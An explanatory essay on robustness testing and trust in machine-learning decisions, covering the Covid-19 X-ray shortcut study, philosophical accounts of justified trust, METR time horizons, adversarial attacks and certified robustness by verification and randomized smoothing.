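# Robustness Testing and When to Trust Automated Decisions

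## What robustness and trust mean for automated decisions

In robustness testing, researchers change the conditions a machine-learning model works under and record where it starts to fail. A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule from examples, so nobody writes the rule, and often nobody can work it out afterwards by examining the model. Hospitals, lenders and carmakers use these models to make or inform decisions, and they have to choose which answers to accept, withhold or pass to a person. Much of their evidence comes from tests, which can be misleading, as early attempts to detect Covid-19 with machine learning showed.

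### The Covid-19 X-ray models

In 2020 several research groups reported models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020; journal version 2021) rebuilt models of this type to find out what they responded to. Most of the original groups had released instructions for building their models but not the models themselves. The team therefore started from one representative design, varied it and audited hundreds of the resulting models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

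A developer usually splits a collection of examples with known answers into training data, from which the model learns a rule, and test data, which are held back to estimate how well the rule will work on new cases. The collections used for the early Covid-19 detectors were flawed because they combined two unrelated sources. DeGrave and colleagues built a collection the same way. The negative images, 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, came from a single American hospital, while the positive images, 408 X-rays from 262 patients, came from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and pictures from around the web. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering or the way patients were positioned, therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. A shortcut is a feature like this, which predicts the answer in the training data but has no bearing on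 the question itself.

The models took several shortcuts. Saliency maps, which colour each part of an image by its influence on the answer, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and laterality markers, the small letters that label the left or right side of the body. The team then trained a second kind of network to redraw negative images so that they resembled positive ones. This network changed the opacity of the lungs, as the disease does, so the images did contain real signs of illness that a model could learn. But it also added and removed markers and altered the images' borders.

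The most telling check was a stress test, a deliberate change to a model's inputs or working conditions to find where it fails. The team took one positive and one negative image and swapped their laterality markers. The negative image's log-odds of Covid-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and the reported p-value implies that only four of them raised the score more than the marker swap did. Moving the shoulders of a negative image up into the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. Both changes greatly increased the model's confidence, the probability or score it attaches to its own answer, without altering the patient's lungs.

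Accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, would have hidden most of this. On the raw counts above, a program that labelled every image "no Covid-19" would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. The study instead used the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A model no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

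The models scored high on held-back images from the same sources as their training data, but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain. "Half" here most plausibly means half of their lead over chance. A difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift, and a change of hospital is an ordinary example.

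The gap might have come from differences in labelling. X-rays published in scientific papers probably show the disease plainly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with lungs that look normal. So the team relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19. The gap remained, as it did with much simpler models. The team also trained models on the Spanish data, where positives and negatives came from one region and one research group. These models did well on Spanish test images and badly on the others. The two Spanish collections still differed in period and number of hospitals, and those differences were apparently enough to cause the gap.

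Models could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam about as well in new hospitals as in the old one. This should worry testers more than the halved score, because if either feature happens to correlate with Covid-19 in both places, a model can pass an outside test by relying on it as a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease.

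Better data help, up to a point. According to Physics World, the team advises that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative images. A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for telltale differences in sharpness and contrast. It found both in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three came from the same Valencian image bank that supplied DeGrave's Spanish positives, so finding no differences in sharpness and contrast doesn't rule out shortcuts based on markers or shoulders. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that the problem is not limited to one disease or one type of model.

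### What "robust" leaves unsaid

Calling the X-ray models "not robust" is less informative than it seems. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of around 370 papers, found the concept ill-defined. Some researchers mean resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make the model get them wrong. Others mean resistance to noise, poor light or a new population. Even "performance", which is supposed to stay steady, can mean accuracy, precision or running time.

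Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a definition with four blanks to fill. The target is whatever should stay stable. The modifier is whatever changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if, for every value m in the domain,

d(T, T when someone sets M to m) ≤ α

where d measures the distance between the two states of the target and α is the tolerance. The definition is causal: it concerns what would happen if someone stepped in and changed M, whether or not anybody does.

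The Covid-19 study contains at least two robustness claims, and the model fails both. The tolerances below are illustrative because the study did not set any.

| Part | Across hospitals | Within one image |
|---|---|---|
| Target | the model's AUC | the model's log-odds for one patient |
| Modifier | the source of the images | the laterality marker |
| Domain | upright frontal X-rays from the Valencia region | marker styles found in the two sources |
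| Tolerance | a fall of 0.05 | the shift that a typical random patch causes |

Changing any entry changes the claim. The team discarded X-rays of patients lying down, so even a pass would not have shown a hospital how the model performs on patients too ill to stand. A model could perform consistently on every scanner in a region and still fail when a few pixels of adversarial noise are added. In a comparison from Freiesleben and Grote, a tolerance that suits a filter for emails from fraudulent publishers would be reckless in a clinic. The domain also has to be specified, because every model's performance drops under some conditions. Without these entries, "the model is robust" is therefore either false or too incomplete to be a claim.

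Robustness also differs from generalization, at least in Freiesleben and Grote's narrow sense of low error on new cases from the same distribution as the training data. The X-ray models generalized very well in this sense, since they did well on held-back images from their own sources. Robustness concerns what happens when the source changes. It is worth having only in a model that already works. A program that gives every X-ray the same score is useless, even though its AUC stays at 0.5 in every hospital.

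An uncertainty estimate weights each possible condition by how likely it is, while a robustness claim applies equally to every condition in the domain. Suppose a hospital group has fifty scanners and the model fails badly on one old machine that takes one image in a hundred. The expected error barely changes, but the claim that the model is robust across the group's scanners is false. Which fact matters more to a patient depends on whether they are scanned on the old machine. Freiesleben and Grote find robustness more useful for judging a model as a whole and uncertainty more useful for a single prediction, where it can help a doctor decide how much weight to give the answer.

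### Trust in a model, in a setting and in one answer

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief. A doctor who trusts the detector reads "Covid-19" and believes it without looking for further evidence. Vandenburgh sets aside the moral side of trust, which concerns goodwill. A person can trust a model in general, in one setting, or for one answer, and evidence for one of these kinds of trust often fails to support the others.

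General trust in a system is the hardest kind to justify, and test results are almost never enough. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a drone-racing system that beat a Swiss champion by half a second. When the organisers altered the course slightly, human champions beat the system easily. Its earlier win was good evidence only of how it would perform on the original course.

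Trusting a model in a particular setting is a more sensible goal, such as on one hospital's scanners and with that hospital's patients. This trust should depend on the model's accuracy there, which, as Vandenburgh notes, is often lower than its score on a curated test set. The trust can also become outdated, because hospitals replace scanners and viruses mutate.

Trusting a single answer requires different evidence from trusting the model overall. Suppose the detector is right for 95 per cent of a hospital's patients. That average does not show which patients are in the other 5 per cent, and someone whose X-ray happens to carry an unusual marker may be much more likely to get a wrong answer than the average suggests. Conversely, a radiologist may reasonably accept one answer from a poor model because she can see the same signs in the lungs herself, though she is then mostly trusting her own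 reading.

### When a decision is high-risk

How much evidence a user should ask for depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. In 2018 a self-driving Uber vehicle killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Academies, its vision system had switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

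Whether anyone can undo an error matters separately from its size. A lender that wrongly refuses an applicant can reconsider the next week, but a surgeon who removes a healthy organ because of a mistaken diagnosis can't undo the removal.

It also matters whether anybody would notice an error, which is easy to forget because unnoticed errors lead to no complaints. The lender never sees the repayments that a refused applicant would have made. The problem was worse for the X-ray detectors. DeGrave and colleagues write that the detectors were appealing partly because they might help hospitals short of laboratory tests. Those hospitals have the fewest laboratory results to check the detectors against, so mistakes would be hardest to see where staff needed the detectors most.

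People can start using a model on limited evidence and correct it as they go if its errors do little harm and are easy to notice and fix. Otherwise, they need stronger evidence before they start, and any robustness claim needs a tight tolerance.

### Five views of what justifies trust

There are five main views of what that evidence should be:

- A measured track record justifies trust: if a model has usually been right in a setting, people there may believe its answers, much as reliabilism in philosophy holds that a belief is justified if the process behind it usually yields true beliefs.
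- Trust should reach only as far as the stress tests that the model has survived, a thought close to the safety condition, on which a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false.
- A model deserves trust when it signals its own likely errors, which requires that its confidence match how often it is right (calibration) and that it withhold answers it rates as too uncertain (abstention).
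- A model deserves trust when its judgements agree with those that people make about the same inputs, and preferably for the same reasons.
- Trust belongs to a division of work between people and machine, one that sends each case to whichever of them is likelier to get it right.

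## The view that a good track record is enough

Supporters of this view judge a model by how often it is right and don't require anyone to understand how it reaches its answers. Their view is a form of reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. He compared a reliable way of forming beliefs to a reliable espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but only a reliable machine is likely to make the next cup good too.

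Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, adapted Goldman's theory to computer simulations and named the result computational reliabilism. Large simulations involve too many steps for any scientist to check, so nobody could justifiably believe their results if that required checking every step. Their principle is that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the principle to machine learning and defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time. He contrasts this with the demand for transparency, which requires users to have some account of how the algorithm got from its input to its output.

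In Goldman's version, a belief from a reliable process is justified even if the believer doesn't know the process is reliable. That is little help to a hospital choosing between two X-ray detectors, because it needs to find out which one is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore require anyone who uses a method to show that a simulation is reliable to have reasons for trusting that method too. They admit they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

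### The indicators of reliability

Durán and Formanek accept four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Verification and validation: verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its results with measurements.
- Robustness analysis, which in their usage means checking whether differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when it would peak, although one of them put the share of people infected 5 to 10 per cent higher.
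- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, which covers the techniques behind a program as well as the program itself. Failures count too, such as the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence when it stands alone.

A machine-learning model usually has no scientific equations to verify it against, so assessing it has to rely more on validation. Durán sorts the indicators into three groups: technical performance, links to established science, and scrutiny by scientists and the public. His example of scrutiny is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers objected that the drug might weaken patients' defences against viruses. The team largely accepted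 the warning, which mattered most for patients with poor immunity, and research on the drug continued.

"A good track record is enough" therefore describes Durán only roughly. He writes that reliability is "not merely a matter of track record", because it also depends on how an algorithm would perform on suitable cases that have not yet come up. He illustrates the difference with a face classifier that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, built in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions, and reported an AUC of 0.954. (Durán reads this as about 95 per cent of faces classified correctly, but an AUC is not a share of correct answers.)

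As a check, Wu and Zhang retrained the classifier on randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, about what guessing would give. So the original model had probably found some consistent difference between the two sets of photographs. But the Covid-19 detectors would presumably have passed the same check, since random labels would also have broken the link between the markers and the diagnosis. Durán rejects the face classifier because it has no connection with what psychologists, social scientists and lawyers know about crime.

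Durán's verdict is sensible but fits awkwardly with his definition. If the classifier gave true answers about most people, the definition would make it reliable, even if it owed little to criminology. Durán could say that the missing science is a sign that the accuracy won't last beyond the original photographs, and he does doubt that it would. Reliability would then still depend on accuracy in use, and the other indicators would be evidence of that accuracy. If he doesn't mean this, he is asking for something besides reliability.

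### What an error-free record proves

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and each new case is an independent draw from the same population. The chance of n cases in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

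p ≈ 3/n

A hospital with 3,000 error-free cases can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model's failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. A model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1 per cent would still produce a record this clean about one time in twenty. With one failure among the 3,000, the hospital could claim only that the rate is below about 0.16 per cent. To claim a rate below 0.01 per cent, it would need 30,000 error-free cases, which would take about four years at twenty cases a day.

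Evaluators should repeat the calculation for each kind of mistake. If 2 per cent of the hospital's patients have the disease, 3,000 cases include only about 60 sick people. A clean record shows only that the model misses fewer than about 5 per cent of the sick, which is the figure that matters to somebody who is ill. Also, only cases with a known true diagnosis count towards n. If staff later confirm the diagnosis in only one case in ten, n is 300 and the bound on the overall error rate is 1 per cent, and even that holds only if the confirmed cases are a random sample.

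All of this applies only to future cases drawn the same way as the past ones. Schuster and Boge (2025) point out in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that it is unclear how to judge when the evidence for an opaque model is sufficient and sufficiently diverse. The 3/n bound helps judge whether there is enough evidence, since it gives the number of cases needed from one population, but it does not help decide how many kinds of hospital, scanner or patient the record should include.

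### How the limit moves with the reliability demanded

A track record can also show a model's limits, but where those limits lie depends on how often the user needs the model to succeed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrates this on its regularly updated page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each of over a hundred tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each AI model, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, measured by the time people take. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80 per cent chance.

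Claude Mythos Preview, a language model from Anthropic, has a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR added the model in May 2026 and warns that it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. The 80 per cent horizon is a little over three hours, according to a secondary report, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. The limit is thus about five times shorter for a user who needs four successes in five than for one who needs only one in two. These figures describe a single model from the spring of 2026. METR has since published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

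An 80 per cent success rate would still be far too low for most medical or financial decisions. If the same curve held at higher success rates, a rough calculation from the two figures above would put the 99 per cent horizon at about four minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon. It explains that an accurate one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result. By the 3/n rule, supporting a success rate above 99 per cent would take about 300 different tasks of similar difficulty without a failure.

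The curve is also least trustworthy at these short lengths. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human working time. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

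The human completion times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in them could plausibly move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. So the figures are better evidence of how fast models are improving than of whether a particular model can handle a three-hour job.

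An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. METR estimates that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with one of these tasks therefore doesn't necessarily have an even chance of success. For the same reason, repeated runs of one task are not independent cases. METR runs each model six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, but a sixth success on a task the model always completes is little evidence of how it will do on any other task.

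Finally, METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, while most real work is messier. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the difference is large. He compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data on tasks inside OpenAI, where the 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations implied. If he is right, a company that relied on the benchmark would give its models tasks that are too long for them.

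### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh argues that even a long record from the right setting is not enough. He accepts that an accurate model can justify belief, but he argues that trusting the model requires knowledge, which is harder to get. In his first example, someone looks at a stopped clock that reads 8:14, and by chance it is 8:14. Their belief is true, and it is justified because clocks are usually right. But they don't know the time, since this clock would have read 8:14 at any hour.

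The comparison with a faulty model is imperfect, because reading clocks is a good method that happened to be applied to a broken clock, whereas a model that relies on a shortcut depends on luck every time it uses the shortcut. Vandenburgh therefore adds a case from the philosophy of law. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence of whose it was is that the Blue Bus company runs 80 per cent of the city's buses. A court that held the company liable in every such case would be right about four times in five. Yet the evidence seems too weak to punish the company or to end the investigation, because market share has no direct bearing on who caused this crash.

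The safety condition explains what is missing in both examples. A belief is safe if it is also true in every nearby possible situation in which the person would still hold it. One minute later, the person looking at the clock would still believe that it was 8:14, and would be wrong. Another company's bus could easily have caused the crash, and the court would still have blamed Blue Bus. An alternative situation w′ is nearby if its distance d(w, w′) from the actual situation w is less than a cut-off ε.

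Suppose a Covid-19 detector is usually right in practice but relies partly on the space above a patient's shoulders, and it correctly diagnoses a sick patient. A healthy patient could easily have stood in the same position and received the same diagnosis. The doctor's belief is therefore true, and justified by the model, but it is unsafe and so isn't knowledge. Vandenburgh adds the premise that only knowledge entitles people to stop inquiring and act, and concludes that the doctor should not trust the model.

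That last premise is the weakest part of the argument. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for a probable infection while they wait for the laboratory result. They are usually right to do so, but they shouldn't cancel the test. The argument is therefore more convincing about when to stop looking for evidence than about when to act.

The safety condition is also hard to apply because nobody has a good way to measure d. Vandenburgh shows that comparing pixels won't work. If a patient stands a few centimetres to the left, almost every pixel may change, although the situation is nearly the same. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a sick patient's, the copy matches the sick patient's X-ray in every pixel, but the situation is very different. Whoever applies the condition has to judge which alternatives could easily have happened.

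### Whether the features matter if the answers are right

A reliabilist can reply that the features a model uses matter only if they make it less accurate in use. Vandenburgh credits this reply to the philosopher Mishra. On this view, people can often judge a model by counting its errors, without having to work out what happens inside it, which few people can do.

Vandenburgh himself gives an example in which an irrelevant feature does no harm. A program has to report whether x is 0 or 1, and it also receives an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. If x is 0, z is 0, and if x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3. The value of y therefore affects the calculation but never the answer, and an inspector would be wrong to reject the program for using y.

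The case for relying on a track record is strongest when a user makes many similar decisions, learns quickly which were wrong, and cares mainly about the total. Suppose a model tells gulls from warblers partly by whether the background contains water. On a coast where nearly all the gulls are near water and nearly all the warblers are not, it could give a good count of the birds for years, and a few misidentified warblers would hardly matter to the survey.

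Vandenburgh's case is stronger when the decision concerns one person, who can reasonably object that it rests on something irrelevant to them. It is also stronger when conditions may change without anyone noticing, because a shortcut works only while the feature it relies on happens to correlate with the answer. For example, a model that identifies gulls by the water around them may miss gulls in a zoo, where there may be no water nearby.

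Durán's version of reliabilism narrows the disagreement, because it also covers cases that haven't happened. But it requires true answers in most of those cases, while the safety condition requires a true answer in every nearby one. The Blue Bus rule could meet the first standard but fails the second. Even if the company's share of the buses rose from 80 to 99 per cent, the court's belief would not be safe, because another company could still easily have caused the crash. Yet a hospital choosing between two detectors would have good reason to prefer one that was right 99 per cent of the time to one that was right 80 per cent, even if both relied on shortcuts. Safety therefore can't replace the track record as a way of comparing models.

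### When the record belongs to a different system

The model in use is often different from the one with the good record, although both sides have so far assumed they are the same. Hatherley (2025) explains why in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*. Patients and their data change, for example, when a hospital replaces its records software, wealthier people move into the area, or a celebrity's diagnosis leads many more people to get checked for a rare disease. Developers respond by retraining the model on newer data, which changes the model too.

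Hatherley cites evidence that retraining a model on extra data sometimes lowers its overall accuracy or its accuracy for the group it serves worst, and that merely changing the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. A doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, might get two different diagnoses. This could also happen on the same day at two hospitals that update their copies separately. Hatherley calls it "update opacity" when even experts cannot tell why the old and new versions disagree.

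Two versions of a model can have the same accuracy score and still have many such disagreements. One way to find them is to calculate a compatibility score, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Suppose both versions are right on 950 of 1,000 test cases and the compatibility score is 96 per cent. The new version then gets 912 of the old version's 950 correct answers right and the other 38 wrong, but it also corrects 38 of the old version's 50 errors. Users who had learned where the old version went wrong now face 38 new errors on cases where they had come to trust the model.

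Frequent updates also limit the evidence available for each version of a model. At twenty cases a day, a model updated monthly handles about 600 cases between updates. Even if it makes no errors, 3/n gives an upper bound of 0.5 per cent on its error rate, five times the bound from the hospital's 3,000 cases. Older cases can be counted only if there is reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour, and the record alone can't show that.

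Hatherley raises a further difficulty for computational reliabilism. The view seems to imply that when a doctor and a model disagree, the doctor should defer to whichever is more reliable. But the model may be more reliable across the whole population, while the doctor is more reliable with local patients or a particular disease. Often there is no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons to the others.

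Acting on a model's answers can also change the population. Durán discusses a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors would have expected it to assume that every patient received the same care, and it did not. If patients with asthma did well because hospitals treated them more intensively, a hospital that used the rating to send them home would remove the care that had made the rating accurate.

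## The view that trust should reach only as far as the stress tests

A track record covers only the cases the model happened to receive. Supporters of stress testing want testers to look for a model's errors deliberately instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. They also want people to rely on the model only within the range of changes where it kept working in testing.

The main argument for this view is that stress tests can find errors that average accuracy doesn't show. Suppose a model gets 9,700 of 10,000 X-rays right, and 270 of its 300 errors fall among the 300 images from one out-of-focus scanner. Its overall accuracy is 97 per cent, but its accuracy is 10 per cent on that scanner and 99.7 per cent on the others. A tester who blurred some sharp images would soon discover this weakness. The hospital could then keep the model away from that scanner and trust it more on the others.

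Testers can also imitate conditions that have not yet occurred, such as the use of a scanner the hospital plans to buy. Stress tests are a practical way to apply the safety condition, because each altered input represents a situation that could easily have arisen. Testers still have to choose which alterations to try, and most of the disagreement about this view is over that choice.

### Searching for the worst case

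The most demanding tests look for the alteration that does the most damage. Testers first fix a threat model, which is the set of alterations they allow. A common one for images lets an attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, which most people would not notice. The testers then look for

max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ in G(x)

where x is the original input, y is its correct answer, f is the model and G(x) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, call this maximum the worst-case loss.

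Trying every altered image is impossible, so most attacks follow the gradient, which shows how fast the loss rises as each input value changes. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full permitted amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps, recalculates the gradient after each one, and pulls the image back into the permitted range whenever a step takes it outside.

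A simple model shows why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.03 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.03, because most of the changes cancel out. If an attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, the changes add up and the score moves by 3, a hundred times as far. A model can cope well with random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

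A successful attack proves that the model can fail on that input, but a failed attack is weaker evidence that the model is robust, since a better attack might have succeeded. Some defences make the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, a problem known as gradient masking. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right under the strongest attack allowed, so the accuracy measured under any actual attack is an upper limit on it.

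AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, reduces this problem. Two of the attacks follow the gradient with automatically chosen step sizes, each using a different loss. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and uses only the model's output, not its gradient, so gradient masking doesn't stop it. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that AutoAttack's developers, Croce and Hein, retested more than 50 defended models and measured lower robust accuracy than the original tests in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

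### Raising the severity step by step

Many problems in ordinary use involve no attacker. Graded tests imitate them by applying one change at rising levels of severity and recording the model's accuracy at each level. Testers can add noise or blur to images, blank out a growing share of the entries in patient records, or reword more and more of a sentence. The change must not alter the correct answer, or the test would count sensible responses as failures.

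Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) give examples of such scales in *TESTIFAI*. In their test of a language model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing, the level is the number of edits to the sentence, from one to five. The edits include typos, synonyms and punctuation changes. For pictures of city driving, they multiply the contrast by factors rising from 1.2 to 3.0.

Suppose a model's accuracy is 95 per cent on unaltered images and 94, 92, 85, 70 and 52 per cent at blur levels 1 to 5. If a hospital tolerates a fall of 5 points, it can accept the model's answers up to level 2. The hospital also has to work out what level 2 looks like on its own scanners, because radiographers won't be familiar with the benchmark's scale.

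Graded tests can hide errors, just as the overall average can. Even with a score of 92 per cent at level 2, the model could be wrong nearly every time for one group of patients. Testers therefore need to break down the results at each level by scanner, age group and any other factor that might matter. The 3/n rule still applies to each group, so 30 error-free images from one scanner show only that the error rate for that scanner is below about 10 per cent.

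### Several changes at once

A model that copes with fog and with motion blur separately may fail when a car drives quickly through fog. The number of combinations to test grows quickly. With three kinds of change, each at one of six levels (including "no change"), there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 settings. One has no changes, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

If the changes acted independently, nobody would need to test the combinations. In an example from Arif and colleagues, a model gets 90 per cent of images right under one change, 80 per cent under another and 70 per cent under a third. Its expected accuracy under all three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50 per cent. This calculation works only if the model is perfect on unaltered images, since otherwise it counts the model's ordinary errors three times. Real changes often interact, and testers can detect this by comparing the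 accuracy under each pair of changes with the product of the individual accuracies.

TestifAI, the tool that Arif and colleagues built, runs all the tests with one or two changes and uses the results to train a second model, which predicts the rest. With three changes to combine, this avoids 125 of the 216 tests, or 58 per cent. This is useful because running all 216 took about 47 hours for one of their five tasks. More than 90 per cent of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but that includes the 91 or so settings used to train the second model.

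The predictions were less accurate when all three changes were at level 3 or above, which is where a safety tester would most want to rely on them. In those cases, the error in the predicted average accuracy reached almost 11 points on one task. Arif and colleagues suggest running a few three-change tests whenever testers suspect that the changes interact in ways that tests of pairs don't reveal. For a hospital with a tolerance of 5 points, the predictions would be a good guide to which combinations to test, but it should run the tests itself before accepting any of them.

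Severe combinations may also produce inputs that no longer make sense. If an image is too dark and blurred for anyone to recognise, we learn little from a model's failure on it. Arif and colleagues tried to filter out such images with a statistical measure of realism, but some images were recognisable while others with the same score were not. Someone who knows the setting therefore has to look at the images and decide which ones still make sense.

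### Proving that no alteration works

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no alteration within a stated set changes the model's answer. It removes the main weakness of testing with known attacks, because it covers every attack within that set, including ones nobody has invented yet. There are two main ways to get a certificate.

Exact verification turns the search for an adversarial example into a problem that a solver can settle completely. It relies on the structure of a neural network, a model made of layers of simple units. In many networks, each unit adds up its inputs to get a number z and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Given the permitted alterations, a verifier first calculates the lowest value l and the highest value u that z could take. If l is above 0, the unit is always on, and if u is below 0, it is always off. Only a unit that could be either needs special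 treatment. For such a unit, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and write its output v as

v ≥ z, v ≥ 0, v ≤ z − l(1 − a), v ≤ u·a

When a is 1, the first and third conditions force v to equal z. When a is 0, the second and fourth force v to be 0. The four conditions therefore describe the unit exactly, and all of them are linear apart from the switch. The solver then looks for an altered input that makes a wrong answer score higher than the right one. Such an input is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is the certificate.

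Tjeng and colleagues applied the method to a network that reads handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to a tenth of its full range. They found adversarial examples for 4.38 per cent of the test images and certified all the rest, so they knew the network's exact robust accuracy for this threat model. This is worth the effort because almost all traditional defences "could be broken again", according to the computer scientist Matthias Hein, quoted in *How to tell whether machine-learning systems are robust enough* (Matheson, 2019).

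The difficulty is the number of switches, since just thirty allow about a billion combinations. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the computation this method requires grows exponentially with the number of units that could be on or off. Tjeng and colleagues handled networks with more than 100,000 units only because most of those units were always on or always off. Verification software can also contain mistakes. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established verifiers.

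Randomized smoothing works with much larger models, because it treats the model as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new, smoothed model out of an ordinary one. The smoothed model makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the ordinary model on all of them, and gives the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the ordinary model gives answer A for a share pA of the noisy copies, and the next most common answer for a share pB. The smoothed model's answer then stays the same for every alteration of length less than

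R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64

The formula comes from picturing the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. Altering the image moves the whole cloud, and some copies may cross into the region where the ordinary model gives another answer. Cohen and colleagues prove that the worst possible region has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. In that case, an alteration of length d reduces the share of copies labelled A from 0.9 to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ converts standard deviations back into a probability. The share is still 61 per cent at d = 0.5. It reaches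 50 per cent at d = 0.64, and beyond that A might no longer be the most common answer.

### What a radius of 0.64 guarantees

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.64 allows an attacker to change a single value by up to 163 of the usual 255 steps, or 100 values by 16 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 5. But a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and if the attacker changes all of them equally, the certificate covers less than half a step each. Making the whole picture one step brighter, which nobody would see, falls outside the certificate, though the model may well handle the change correctly.

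The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. If the smoothed model mistakes a healthy patient for a sick one, a radius of 0.64 means only that it will make the same mistake on every copy of the image altered by less than that amount. The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, so a hospital that certified it and then installed the faster, ordinary model would have no guarantee.

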